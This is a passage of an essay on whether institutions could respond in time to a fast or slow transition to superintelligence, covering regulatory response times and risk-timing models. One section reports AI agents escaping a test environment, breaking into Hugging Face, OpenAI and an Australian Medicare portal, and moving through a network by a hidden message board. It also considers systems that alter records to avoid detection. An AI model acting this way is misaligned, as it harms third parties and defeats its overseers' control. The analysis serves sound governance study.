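This is the condition used so far, with the detection delay written out. A two-month delay makes almost no difference if the cycle time *T* is 26 years, but two rounds pass during that delay if *T* is one month.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained why responses to new technologies tend to come late. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

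*R* grows during *D*. Banning a method of embryo selection in its first year would upset a few clinics and their clients. If a serious side effect appeared only at age 40, as in the earlier example, a ban would have to overcome opposition from a whole industry and from millions of voters who were enhanced themselves or had enhanced children. So although a long cycle time gives people more time to respond, the technology can also gain defenders in that time.

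Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse, keeping several technical options open, and choosing systems that still work tolerably when someone makes a mistake. For example, many small power stations leave more room to change course than a few very large ones.

Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but often manageable. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article reviewing about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that control has gone fairly well when a new technology does harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant. It has also gone well in nuclear power and aviation, where competent organisations run a limited number of expensive systems and can build precautions into them. Control has been slower and more contentious when scientists had only just discovered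 what caused the harm, or when the harm depended on how people reacted to the technology.

The article lists genetic enhancement of children's intelligence, which might set off a competitive race and widen inequality, as an example of harm that depends on how people react. So embryo enhancement is not an easy case for regulators, even though its cycle is slow. General-purpose AI probably isn't easy either, since the article also lists technologies with diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hard cases.

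Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this difficulty the pacing problem. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he says it occurs when a fast-developing technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. He thinks the law may even be slowing down, because legislatures are gridlocked and agencies find it harder to issue rules. Meanwhile, far more people are producing new technology. Bess notes that science, engineering and technology employed 0.03% of American workers in 1850 and 4.2% in 2001.

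Marchant's remedy is "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court enforces directly. These are quicker to write and easier to change than laws, and they can still have force. Leading journals, for example, will publish stem cell research only if the scientists show they followed agreed standards. But when he and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI, about two-thirds had no public mechanism for enforcing their commitments. *R* ends with enforcement, so most of these programmes would not count as a completed response.

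### Five responses and their dates

**Ozone.** In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported them in 1976, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments agreed to cooperate but set no limits. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and its first limit, a freeze on CFC consumption, applied from July 1989. That was about fifteen years after the first warning, which matches the invented response time in the earlier examples.

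The Protocol at first required only a 50% cut. Its signatories had agreed to review it regularly in light of new science, and in 1990 they replaced the cut with a complete phase-out. They took less than three years to make this correction, compared with thirteen to reach the original agreement.

In June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck warned the US government that using the bomb without notice would start an arms race. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, almost 25 years after the committee's warning. By then Britain, France and China also had the bomb,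 and it was too late to prevent the arms race that the committee had feared.

**Recombinant DNA.** In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. A letter in *Science* in September 1973 reported that some of them worried about creating dangerous organisms, and in July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments. Scientists discussed safety rules at the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the first guidelines in June 1976, sixteen months after the conference, and could withdraw funding from institutions that ignored them. The NIH relaxed the rules within three years, when the risks looked smaller than people had feared.

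*Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this quick response to public agencies' strong control over research they fund, and to the small number of scientists involved, most of whom knew each other. It adds that the good outcome is little evidence that the decision was good, because nobody could calculate the risk beforehand and the scientists may have been lucky.

In December 2015, an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed with heritable genome editing until its safety was established. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited. China's health ministry had banned the procedure in 2003 but without criminal penalties, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. China's specific criminal offence took effect in March 2021, 27 months after the announcement. The World Health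 Organization published nonbinding recommendations in July 2021, and no worldwide treaty has followed.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Its main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law has since moved most of them to December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

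| Response | Starting point | Rule adopted | Duties apply | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | June 1974 | September 1987 | July 1989 | 15.0 |
| Nuclear weapons | June 1945 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 24.7 |
| Recombinant DNA (US) | September 1973 | June 1976 | June 1976 | 2.8 |
| Embryo editing (China) | November 2018 | December 2020 | March 2021 | 2.3 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 6.6 |

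The starting points are debatable. If we count the 2015 summit as the first warning about embryo editing, China took more than five years instead of 2.3. The AI Act's figure starts from a draft law, so it leaves out all the earlier discussion. The table also includes only dangers that eventually got a rule, which makes institutions look quicker than they are. Marchant recalls people insisting in about 2006 that only hard law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to it.

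Both short responses came from one country that already had some authority over the people concerned, while both of the longest needed agreement among many states, some of them enemies. Responding to a Singularity would be more like the longest cases, because a country that banned enhancement or advanced AI would still be exposed to whatever its neighbours produced. National rules could provide some extra time, though, if only a few countries were able to develop these technologies.

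One round of embryo enhancement lasts about 26 years, slightly longer than the slowest response in the table. On these figures, premise 3 is plausible for the embryo path as long as the warning comes at the start of a round. The premise fails if the first sign of harm appears when enhanced people are middle-aged and the danger is only one round away.

### Emergency vaccines in 2020

Institutions can move much faster than this. The World Health Organization learned of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020, less than a year later and three weeks after the companies applied.

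Much of the work was already complete when the emergency began. Congress had given the FDA its emergency powers in 2004, so the agency did not have to wait for a new law. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003 and knew which protein a vaccine should target. The US government also saved time by ordering 100 million doses in July 2020, before the main trial started, so Pfizer could prepare for large-scale production before knowing whether the vaccine worked. The epidemic sped up the trial, because researchers can compare infection rates sooner when many people are catching the disease.

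Agreement came quickly because many people were dying and by then everyone knew the cause. Dangers from enhanced humans or advanced AI might be much harder to see before it is too late to act.

Even so, some procedures kept their normal pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key FDA meeting on the vaccine came almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead. Fifteen days matters little in a 26-year cycle but would be about half of a one-month cycle.

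Regulators also responded quickly to side effects, because doctors were already reporting them to a national system. In April 2021, US agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after nearly seven million doses had been given and six cases of a rare clotting disorder had been reported. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning.

Unlike in the other five cases, the FDA was removing an obstacle to a product that governments and most of the public wanted. A rule against a dangerous technology usually has to overcome opposition from people who profit from it. Regulatory delay also keeps a vaccine off the market, because companies may not sell it until the regulator approves it. Most software needs no such approval, so it stays in use while the regulator decides what to do.

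This difference helps the human path to some extent, because many medical procedures need approval in advance. Since late 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications to start a pregnancy with a deliberately edited embryo. Inaction by regulators therefore holds back embryo editing, but clinics can keep selling polygenic screening.

### Eighty months in doublings and generations

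The AI Act's journey from proposal to high-risk duties takes almost 80 months. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems complete half the time, has recently doubled about every four months, and about every seven months over the longer record. Dividing the first period by each of the others gives

$$\frac{80}{4} = 20 \text{ doublings}, \qquad \frac{80}{7} \approx 11 \text{ doublings}.$$

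Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by about a million, and eleven multiply it by about two thousand. The same 80 months is 6.7 years, about a quarter of a 25-year human generation. If a parliament began work on a law of this kind when the first enhanced children were born, the law could be in force by the time they started school.

The comparison illustrates how differently the same law would fare on the two paths, but it doesn't prove that institutions will fail to control AI. Nobody knows how the danger from an AI system grows with its time horizon. A system that can do week-long programming tasks is not necessarily seven times as dangerous as one that can do day-long tasks. The danger could rise sharply at one particular ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers, and hardly change for several doublings before and after. A doubling is also a measure of progress and need not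 coincide with one round of recursive self-improvement. Premise 3 depends on the number of rounds left before a danger becomes irreversible, and these figures don't include that number.

The 80-month figure is for the slow part of the law. The Act's bans, for example on some kinds of social scoring, applied from February 2025. Its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, about 51 months after the proposal, or 13 doublings at the faster rate. The Commission's original draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, so a slow law can still cover a development that occurs while legislators are writing it.

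Extrapolating the doublings to December 2027 assumes that the trend continues. METR's measurements show about eight doublings in the three years between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Those doublings multiplied the length of the tasks by roughly 250, which is already a large change for lawmakers to keep up with.

Using a human generation as the unit of comparison somewhat overstates the time regulators would have, because clinics could improve their methods every few years. Regulators would have to keep up with those improvements as well as with the enhanced adults.

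### Two break-ins and how long they took to notice

Two incidents in 2026 involving AI agents built by OpenAI give some real values for *D*, the delay in detection. They show how quickly a company and a government noticed AI systems doing things nobody had authorised, though neither incident was a catastrophe or an intelligence explosion.

In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates the first recovered action to 9 July and the entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. By the time Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, the agents had taken about 17,600 recorded actions. OpenAI (2026) published a statement about it on 21 July.

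According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI team noticed around late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that some agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems came two weeks later.

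The monitoring tool worked, so the company's failure on 27 June came at the agreement stage. People saw the evidence but underestimated how serious it was. That judgement may have been reasonable at the time, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to do suspicious things. This is a small version of Collingridge's dilemma, because OpenAI could have ended the test easily in June, but the reason for doing so became obvious only in July. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out, the agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials.

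An independent analysis came later still. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research published the 91-page document on 26 August. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the warnings in May and June.

The second incident to come to light happened before the first. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company discovered the access in a review of its agents' behaviour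 that it began after the Hugging Face incident.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament:

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
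| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

The government did not know about the intrusion for 83 of the 97 days. Its own systems did not detect it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation would examine why. Once the agency's staff read the email, they confirmed the problem in four days, including a weekend. OpenAI took 54 days, or perhaps somewhat less, to find the incident and another 29 to report it. A rule requiring companies to report such incidents within a few days could remove most of those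 29 days, but it would not shorten the time before the company knew.

A detection delay of 83 days is about two-thirds of a doubling at the four-month rate, and at present it is much shorter than the time it takes to make rules. Adding it to the shortest response in the table, China's 27 months, gives about 30 months. If rounds of AI improvement took a month, a problem would have to appear about 30 rounds before it became irreversible. In a fast takeoff lasting hours or days, the delay in detection alone would leave no time to respond.

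Teachers, doctors and parents would see enhanced children every day, and none of them would work for the company that designed the children's genes. Outsiders who want to know what an AI agent does inside a company depend largely on that company's records and its willingness to share them. The incidents did lead to action, including pauses in some of OpenAI's work, and they strengthened the case in Australia for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. But a more capable system that tried to avoid detection might leave fewer traces, or alter the records investigators need.

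### Preparing before the explosion

If institutions can't respond quickly enough during a transition, they might do some of the work beforehand. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought develop this idea in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think automated research would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

To show what that would mean, they imagine the discoveries and political changes of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. In this version, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier course.

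In this version, everything speeds up equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something worse, because technology would accelerate while people still thought, talked and learned at their usual speed. They compare it to living through the century at its normal pace with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This comparison is somewhat too pessimistic because the people in it have no new tools, and their paper goes on to discuss how AI could help.

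MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend early work on dangers that would arrive before the AI that could help with them, or that can only be prevented before that AI arrives. They accept waiting on some other problems, because superintelligent AI, if it does what people want, could solve them better than we can. Searching by hand for new drugs, for example, makes less sense if AI will soon do it much faster.

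A group trying to seize power with AI's help is an example of the first situation. It might succeed using systems well short of superintelligence, and would then control the superintelligence that everyone else had hoped to consult.

Institutions can miss the chance to respond to a new danger for several reasons. Treaties take years to negotiate, and better advice wouldn't necessarily shorten the process much. Political leaders serve terms of several years, so whoever holds office when an intelligence explosion starts may still be there when it ends. People also agree more easily on fair rules before they know who will benefit. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the future's resources to a 20% chance of having everything. They could agree to share while the outcome was still uncertain, but the winner would have little reason to offer such a deal afterwards.

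Some proposed preparations would shorten particular stages of a response. Governments could agree in advance on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the point where AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. This would speed up agreement, because nobody would have to debate whether a series of small advances added up to something serious. The trigger would need a reliable measure, though, and companies might dispute whether they had reached the threshold. Governments could also give civil servants in sensitive posts access to the best AI systems and training in how to use them, and design institutions for new problems in advance.

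AI could speed up the institutions themselves. It might check factual claims, forecast the effects of a policy, draft rules, and find bargains that negotiators had missed. It could help inspectors verify compliance with a treaty without revealing everything they saw. It could also help detect dangers by reading far more logs than human staff can. OpenAI's search for misbehaviour covered billions of evaluation and training runs.

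These improvements would affect some stages more than others. The AI Act took about 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and 40 more will pass before most of the high-risk duties apply. Even if AI had eliminated the first period, the second would still be long enough for ten doublings at the four-month rate. AI might shorten the second period too, since part of the delay came from slow work on technical standards, which AI might write much faster. Companies would still need time to change what they do, and a legislature that let AI do all its negotiating might produce laws that the public didn't accept.

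AI could even lengthen the agreement stage. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that it will produce persuasive arguments for false claims, and that people will come to distrust good arguments too in response. The companies that made CFCs disputed the science for years without AI.

They hope AI advisers will earn trust through a record of accurate forecasts and sound answers that people can check. That record takes time to build, so officials who started testing the advisers only after an explosion had begun would have to either trust them without it or keep working at their old speed.

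## Whether more time lowers the risk

Whether having more time to act lowers the risk depends on the kind of danger, though both sides tend to take it for granted that it does (premise 4 of the human-pace argument). A slower transition makes some accidents easier to avoid, but it also exposes people for longer to dangers that are present throughout.

### State risk and step risk

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which build up over time, from step risks, which come from a transition. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since a large one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Its clearest example of a step risk is AI, and it says that a step risk does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

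If that were true of the Singularity, premise 4 would be false, because a slow transition would carry the same step risk as a fast one and more state risk. The human-pace argument therefore needs the stronger claim that people would use the extra years to make the step itself safer.

Let *h* be the background hazard, meaning the yearly rate of catastrophes from everything except the transition. Let *T* be the length of the transition in years and *s* its step risk. Then

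$$\text{total risk} = 1 - (1 - s) \cdot e^{-hT}$$

where *1 − s* is the chance of surviving the step and *e^(−hT)* is the chance of surviving everything else in the meantime. Suppose that the step risk is 20% for a one-year transition and 5% for a thirty-year one. These inputs are invented, but they show how the two kinds of risk trade off:

| Background hazard per year | Total risk, one-year transition | Total risk, thirty-year transition |
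|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.6% | 20% | 21% |
| 1% | 21% | 30% |

The two paths are equally dangerous when the hazard is just under 0.6% a year. That is a high rate, which would give humanity a 45% chance of catastrophe within a century. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses much lower estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. It concludes that delaying superintelligence by a year would reduce total risk if the only other dangers were natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage. That list omits engineered pandemics, but Ord's estimate for them, one in thirty over the next century, adds only about 0.03% a year. With a hazard that low, the thirty-year transition would be safer even if it only reduced the step risk from 20% to 19%.

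Bostrom also considers present state risks low compared with the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, another summary by the reading group on his book. In a reply included there, Kenzi Amodei argues that astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation, so some stage between a bare star and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard to pass. If that stage lies ahead of humanity, something usually stops civilisations at about this point. It probably isn't a runaway AI, because an AI that colonised space would be visible too. The argument is a reason to worry about unknown state risks, but it can't supply a value for *h*, because the hard stage may be the origin of life, which is behind us.

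### If the danger does not end

The formula favours speed in one respect, because it counts only one year of background hazard for the fast transition, as if a completed Singularity ended pandemics and nuclear war. People who expect this often say that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a limited period of high risk followed by safety.

According to Harris's summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad doubts that humanity will pass through a dangerous period of less than 50 centuries and then face a risk below 1% per century. One argument for this hypothesis is that human wisdom will catch up with human power, but Thorstad finds no precise version of this convincing. Another is that people will settle other planets, but that wouldn't protect them from the most worrying dangers, such as bioterrorism and misaligned AI.

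Thorstad thinks the best argument that risk will eventually fall is economic. As societies get richer, they become willing to spend more on safety, so risk first rises and then falls. He objects that the model behind this argument ties risk to consumption, when the worst dangers probably come from technology. The model also assumes that enough work on safety will succeed and that societies will choose the best policy.

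One reader of the summary complained that Thorstad dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks) in a footnote, although it is the main reason many people believe in a time of perils. Another replied that the idea of an AI that fixes everything forever is popular in a few subcultures but "severely unproven".

This matters a great deal to the worked example. Take the hazard of 1% a year, at which the fast path looked better, and count thirty years on both paths. The slow path still has a total risk of 30%. The fast path's total depends on what superintelligence does to the hazard afterwards:

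| Hazard after the fast transition | Total risk over thirty years |
|---|---|
| 1% a year (unchanged) | 41% |
| 0.5% a year | 31% |
| 0.01% a year (1% per century) | 21% |

With these step risks, a faster transition is worthwhile only if completing it lowers the yearly hazard by about 0.6 percentage points or more. On these grounds, it would not be worth hurrying towards a superintelligence that was safe but couldn't stop other people's wars and weapons.

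### What people could do with the time

The main argument for having more time is that people learn from their mistakes. Nielsen's 2024 essay *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* quotes von Neumann's view that the only safeguard against dangerous technology is "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". People couldn't make such a sequence of decisions during a machine takeoff that lasted an afternoon.

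But taking the same risks over more years doesn't in itself make them smaller. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* used Bostrom's image of discovery as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys civilisation. The commenter argued that drawing faster brings the black ball sooner, but that people would eventually draw it anyway.

In a passage of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that running dangerous experiments sooner leaves the cumulative risk unchanged unless the hazard is convex in the rate of experimentation. The hazard is convex if doubling the number of experiments in a year more than doubles that year's hazard. For example, if the hazard grows with the square of the number of experiments, one experiment a year for ten years adds up to 10 units of risk, while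 ten in one year add up to 100. The hazard could be convex if faster experimentation left people less time to learn from each result before the next experiment, or if the same few inspectors had to check everything.

Their conclusion favours slowness less than this example suggests. Dangerous technologies already exist, so halting progress isn't safe, and the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. In an earlier version of the paper, they point out that faster progress reduces the time civilisation spends at each dangerous level of technology.

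Time also allows for tests and warning signs. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models a developer who can test an AI system repeatedly before launching it. The system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 95% chance of catastrophe would pass three tests in a row only about once in 8,000 attempts. A system with a 20% chance would pass all three about half the time, and one with a 10% chance about three-quarters of the time. The tests therefore catch extremely dangerous systems but are poor at distinguishing a 20% risk from a 10% risk. They also help only if the developer will wait after a failure. The best policy in the model is to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, which works better than any fixed delay.

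A slow transition should also make it easier for rivals to bargain. Vinge wrote in 1998 that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer", and he hoped for one, though he expected the transition to be very fast. He considered few developments truly deadly, but one was a hard takeoff during an arms race, in which two military programmes take huge risks in their final hours. A one-month lead would be decisive in a takeoff that lasted a week. In a takeoff of thirty years, the same lead would be about 0.3% of the total, and the country behind would have time to negotiate before doing anything reckless.

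OpenAI made a related case in its February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, suggesting that it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and for the takeoff after it to be slow. A slow takeoff would give people more time to adapt and to solve safety problems by experiment. An early start would help to keep the takeoff slow, because a new system would have fewer spare chips to expand onto. In his 2025 essay on a gentle Singularity, Altman described a takeoff that had already begun and that he expected people to find manageable. He was forecasting how the transition would feel rather than arguing about which kind would be safest.

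### Wasted years and new dangers

Extra time helps only if people use it. Governments signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and thirty years later the world was emitting over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels each year. Governments had a public warning, improving science and as much time as the slow transition in the worked example allows. But electricity from new solar farms became more than 80% cheaper during the 2010s, so governments now have much better means of cutting emissions if they choose to.

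Research on remedies may depend more on whether people see a danger than on how many years they have. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that scientists would probably turn to solutions once a technological danger became obvious. In that case faster science could lower the chance of extinction, and a policy that slowed all research would delay the remedies too. However, the paper gives only about a 50:50 chance that faster science reduces existential risk.

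A long transition also gives more people time to acquire the means to cause mass harm. Vinge feared in 1998 that smaller groups would come to use weapons of mass destruction. Nielsen asks whether science will eventually discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get weapons that could kill nearly everyone, and Nielsen thinks such weapons are probably far easier to develop today. He also warns that amplifying human intelligence might help against a rogue AI but create new opportunities for misuse.

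In the worked example, this would make *h* rise over time. If *h* started at 0.2% a year and rose by 0.05 percentage points each year, the total risk of the thirty-year transition would be 29% instead of 11%. The one-year transition would stay at 20%.

However, the spread of dangerous capabilities depends on technological progress as well as time. Nielsen expects superintelligence to bring recipes for ruin sooner, and a fast transition lasting one year might produce decades' worth of discoveries. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an extinction hazard that rises as AI increases economic output. In that model, a planner who is more than mildly risk-averse would essentially never choose to develop such AI, whatever the growth rate. A fast transition avoids the rising hazard only if defences improve at least as quickly as weapons.

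*Superintelligence 27* also mentions Bostrom's concern that a slower takeoff, though it may be easier to control, is more likely to produce several competing powers. Whether that is worse than a single winner depends on who would win. Someone who fears that a small group will use AI to seize power has reason to prefer several competitors.

### The people who die while others wait

Bostrom's 2026 paper is mainly about another harm of delay, the deaths that occur in the meantime. About 62 million people die every year. At that rate, 1.8 billion people would die in the 29 years between the end of the fast transition and the end of the slow one. Many of them might survive if superintelligence arrived sooner and could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

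His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises average life expectancy whenever

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%.

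People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

where *m₀* is the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m₁* is the rate after a successful launch (1/1400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Suppose that the risk starts at 50%. If safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, people should wait a little over nine years, until it is about 19%. If the risk halves each year, they should wait just under four years. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at once, because more of them would die waiting than the extra safety would save.

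Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, uses the same reasoning, but in his model the drawback of waiting is that something else might cause human extinction first. To maximise the chance that humanity survives, people should wait as long as each year of delay raises the chance of a safe launch by more than this background risk. If the launch risk falls by 10% of its current value each year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, they should wait until the launch risk is about 1%.

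With almost the same rate of safety progress, the acceptable risk is 19% in Bostrom's model and 1% in Binder's. The results differ because Bostrom counts every death from ageing and disease, at 2.5% of the population a year, while Binder counts only the end of humanity. Bostrom considers only the interests of living people, and acknowledges that very long delays can be best if future generations count. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter defending the analysis said that considering only living people was not necessarily right all things considered, but might be part of the right view. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

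Waiting would do less harm if medicine improved in the meantime. Bostrom writes that if people became confident of a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to postpone AGI for 50 years. Decades of research on human genes might produce treatments for ageing as well as more intelligent children. Deaths during the wait would then be a weaker objection to the human path.

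In Binder's model, rivalry can also cut short a delay that would benefit everyone. A government that fears destruction in a war faces a higher hazard than humanity as a whole. If it puts its own hazard at 1% a year, it will launch once the risk falls to about 9%. If researchers then publish a safety technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 8%, the government launches immediately, although humanity would have done better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. More safety research can therefore increase the danger if it leads someone to stop waiting.

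### Problems that allow one attempt

A central objection in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that some problems might give people only one attempt, however long they prepare. Engineers normally make machines safe by watching early versions fail, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Methods that had worked on weaker systems might stop working on one that could escape human control. Adler stresses in a review of the book that this claim is about superintelligence, not today's systems. If the objection is right, the step risk in the formula would stay high even if *T* were very large.

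Preparation can still improve a single attempt. Nobody had landed on the Moon before Apollo 11, but the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface two months earlier. Bostrom thinks something similar is possible with AI, and that the timing of the preparation matters more than its length. Until AGI exists, researchers must work without knowing its design. Once they have it, they can run it in confinement, increase its abilities gradually and use it to help with safety work. He expects this work to progress very rapidly for some weeks or months, stay fast for about another year, and then slow as the easier problems run out. In his models, the best policy is therefore often to reach AGI quickly and pause there for months or a few years before full deployment.

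That answer is good if a confined system behaves like a free one. Yudkowsky and Soares have no reason to grant this, since the test that matters is the one the system could win. If they are right, extra time helps mainly by producing people who are better at getting things right the first time. According to Bostrom, they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to help humanity through the transition after a long delay. Enhanced humans would then help prepare for machine superintelligence rather than substitute for it.

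The objection is much weaker against biological enhancement. The first enhanced children would probably have abilities that some people already have, and a bad result in a few hundred of them would be a tragedy but would not threaten humanity. Geneticists could change the method before the next group. They would lose much of that advantage if they ran many rounds of selection in the laboratory before any child was born.

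## Whether the human path would stay slow and come first

Even if biological enhancement satisfied all four premises of the human-pace argument, people could still face a fast machine takeoff. Enhanced people might build the machines, or others might build them while the first enhanced children were still growing up.

### From smarter people to smarter machines

If embryo enhancement works, then after two rounds, or about fifty years, a few thousand exceptionally able people might be looking for the next improvement. They would need 26 years to turn each biological design into a working adult, but only months to improve software. According to *Superintelligence 6*, genetic enhancement gets easier while the methods are improving and harder once people have taken the best gains, so software would become more attractive just as the biological work became difficult. Bostrom also writes in his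 book that even the transistors of 2014 worked on a timescale ten million times shorter than neurons, and he thought machine intelligence had vastly greater potential than any brain.

If the enhanced did switch, the cycle time would fall from 26 years to a few months partway through the transition. Institutions would have had fifty years of practice with enhanced people, but that would not lengthen the machine takeoff. *SRG 4* sums up Bostrom's survey of routes to superintelligence by saying that most of them probably end in machines.

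Enhanced people might also be better at making those machines safe. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of Bostrom's book, enhancement is itself a path to superintelligence and so carries some of the same danger, but it could help people solve the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligence from acting against human interests.

Bostrom's own analysis starts with an imaginary device that speeds up literally everything. It would make no difference, because the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. Enhancement therefore matters only if it speeds up some activities more than others. Suppose that it multiplies the speed of AI development by *a* and the speed of some kind of preparation by *b*. By the time AI arrives, people will have done

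$$\frac{b}{a}$$

times as much of that preparation as they would have done without enhancement. For example, if AI is thirty years away and *a* is 2, it arrives in fifteen years instead. If safety research goes three times as fast, researchers get through one and a half times as much of it. If treaty negotiations go no faster, diplomats get through half as much.

Bostrom gives a hypothetical case in which time matters more than intelligence. In it, a future weapon would give any later war a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation, so countries would have to learn to live in peace before anyone invented it. Learning to do so might take generations however clever people were, and enhancement would mostly bring the weapon sooner.

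He thought the control problem was different because solving it calls for foresight and theory more than experience. Engineers can build AI largely by trial and error, but progress on control may depend on extremely able people. More intelligent societies are also more likely to see that the problem needs solving. He therefore expected enhancement to help research on control more than AI development, and tentatively concluded that it was desirable as far as an intelligence explosion was concerned.

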